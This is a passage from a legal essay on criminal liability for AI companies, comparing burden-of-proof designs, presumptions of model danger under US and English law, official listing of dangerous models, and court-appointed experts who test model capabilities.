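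Congress would therefore have to write Slabe's offence carefully. If negligence were an element, the prosecutor would have to prove it, and the company could not be made to prove the opposite. If the elements were only harm and deployment, with precautions as a separate defence, the offence would probably be constitutional under *Patterson*. Some judges might see this as a drafting trick, and the Court warned in *Patterson* that legislatures can't reassign burdens of proof without limit. Slabe rejects full strict liability because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. His precautions defence only partly answers that objection, because a careful company with poor records could still be convicted.

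Workplace safety law imposes a similar burden. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to protect people must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The English Court of Appeal upheld this burden in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), partly because the employer was in a good position to know what it could have done.

The main drawback of Slabe's design is that it applies only after harm has occurred. If the customer had been caught before attacking the hospital, there would be no offence. This makes the design a poor way to deal with a model that could help kill thousands of people.

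### A presumption of danger

A legislature might keep danger as an element of the offence but require courts to presume it after an official finding. If the institute reported that the model could shut down a hospital, the company would have to prove that the model couldn't. This would help the prosecutor more than any other design in the table, but it would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

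In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), a judge told jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Intention was an element of the murder charge. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors could have thought they had to find intention, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Under *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), a presumption that shifts the burden of persuasion on an element to the defendant is unconstitutional even if the defendant can rebut it.

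A judge can sometimes tell jurors that they *may* infer one fact from another. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the Court allowed jurors to infer that the people in a car possessed the guns found in it, provided the inference was reasonable on the facts of the case and the jurors were free to reject it. A judge could perhaps also let jurors infer from the institute's tests that a model is dangerous. But that would add little to what the prosecutor could argue anyway, and somebody from the institute would still have to give evidence.

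Congress could get closer to its aim by changing what prosecutors have to prove. If the crime were supplying a model after the institute had put it on an official list, the jury would decide whether the model was on the list and whether the company supplied it. Jurors in drug trials likewise don't decide whether heroin deserves to be illegal. The offence would then resemble disobeying an order, and the company would need the same chance to challenge the listing as it would have to challenge an order.

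English courts have more freedom. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, but in *Salabiaku v France* (1988) the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against the accused that stay within reasonable limits. When an English statute puts a burden of proof on the accused, a court asks whether the burden is proportionate. If it isn't, the court may be able to read the statute as imposing only an evidential burden. The accused then has to point to enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

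In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords considered two cases together. A man found drunk in his car had to prove that he was not likely to drive it, which the judges thought fair because the facts were within his knowledge. A man accused of belonging to a banned terrorist group had a defence if he had taken no part in it since the ban. The judges held by three to two that he only had to raise that defence, because proving it could be very hard and he faced up to ten years in prison.

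An AI company that has the model, the engineers and the computers looks more like the driver, while a former employee without access to the model looks more like the man in the terrorism case. An English court might therefore accept the presumption for a company facing a fine and weaken it for an individual facing prison. But even a company could hardly prove that a model cannot do something, which is a strong reason to impose only an evidential burden.

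### Court-appointed experts

A judge could make trials for existing offences easier by appointing an expert. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges do this in both criminal and civil cases. Either side may suggest names, question the expert before trial and cross-examine them in front of the jury. In a criminal case, the expert's fee comes from public funds.

In the made-up case, the expert could run the model with the public scaffold, the company's scaffold and the institute's, then report which parts of the higher score came from the scaffold. Lawyers for both sides could comment on the plan before the first run. That might remove disputes about marking and faulty software, and would particularly help an individual who couldn't afford an expert. It would not settle what "capable of" means or what the executives knew.

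Judges rarely use this power. In a survey of federal judges by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, published by the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, only about 20% had ever appointed such an expert. In the best-known example, a civil case, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists in 1996 to examine claims that silicone breast implants caused disease. Two years later they reported that the evidence did not support a link between the implants and the main diseases in dispute.

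Jurors may trust a court-appointed expert too readily. Rule 706 lets the judge decide whether to tell them that the court appointed the expert, and in a criminal trial there is a good case for not telling them. A neutral expert would also be hard to find, because so many testers have ties to AI companies, and the judge can't appoint anyone who refuses.

English criminal judges rely more on the parties' own experts. Under the Criminal Procedure Rules, they can order the experts to meet before trial and write down what they agree and disagree about. The meeting would cost far less than a new round of testing, and it might show that the experts agree on all three scores and disagree only about which scaffold the law allows. If several defendants want expert evidence on the same issue, the judge can limit them to one expert between them.
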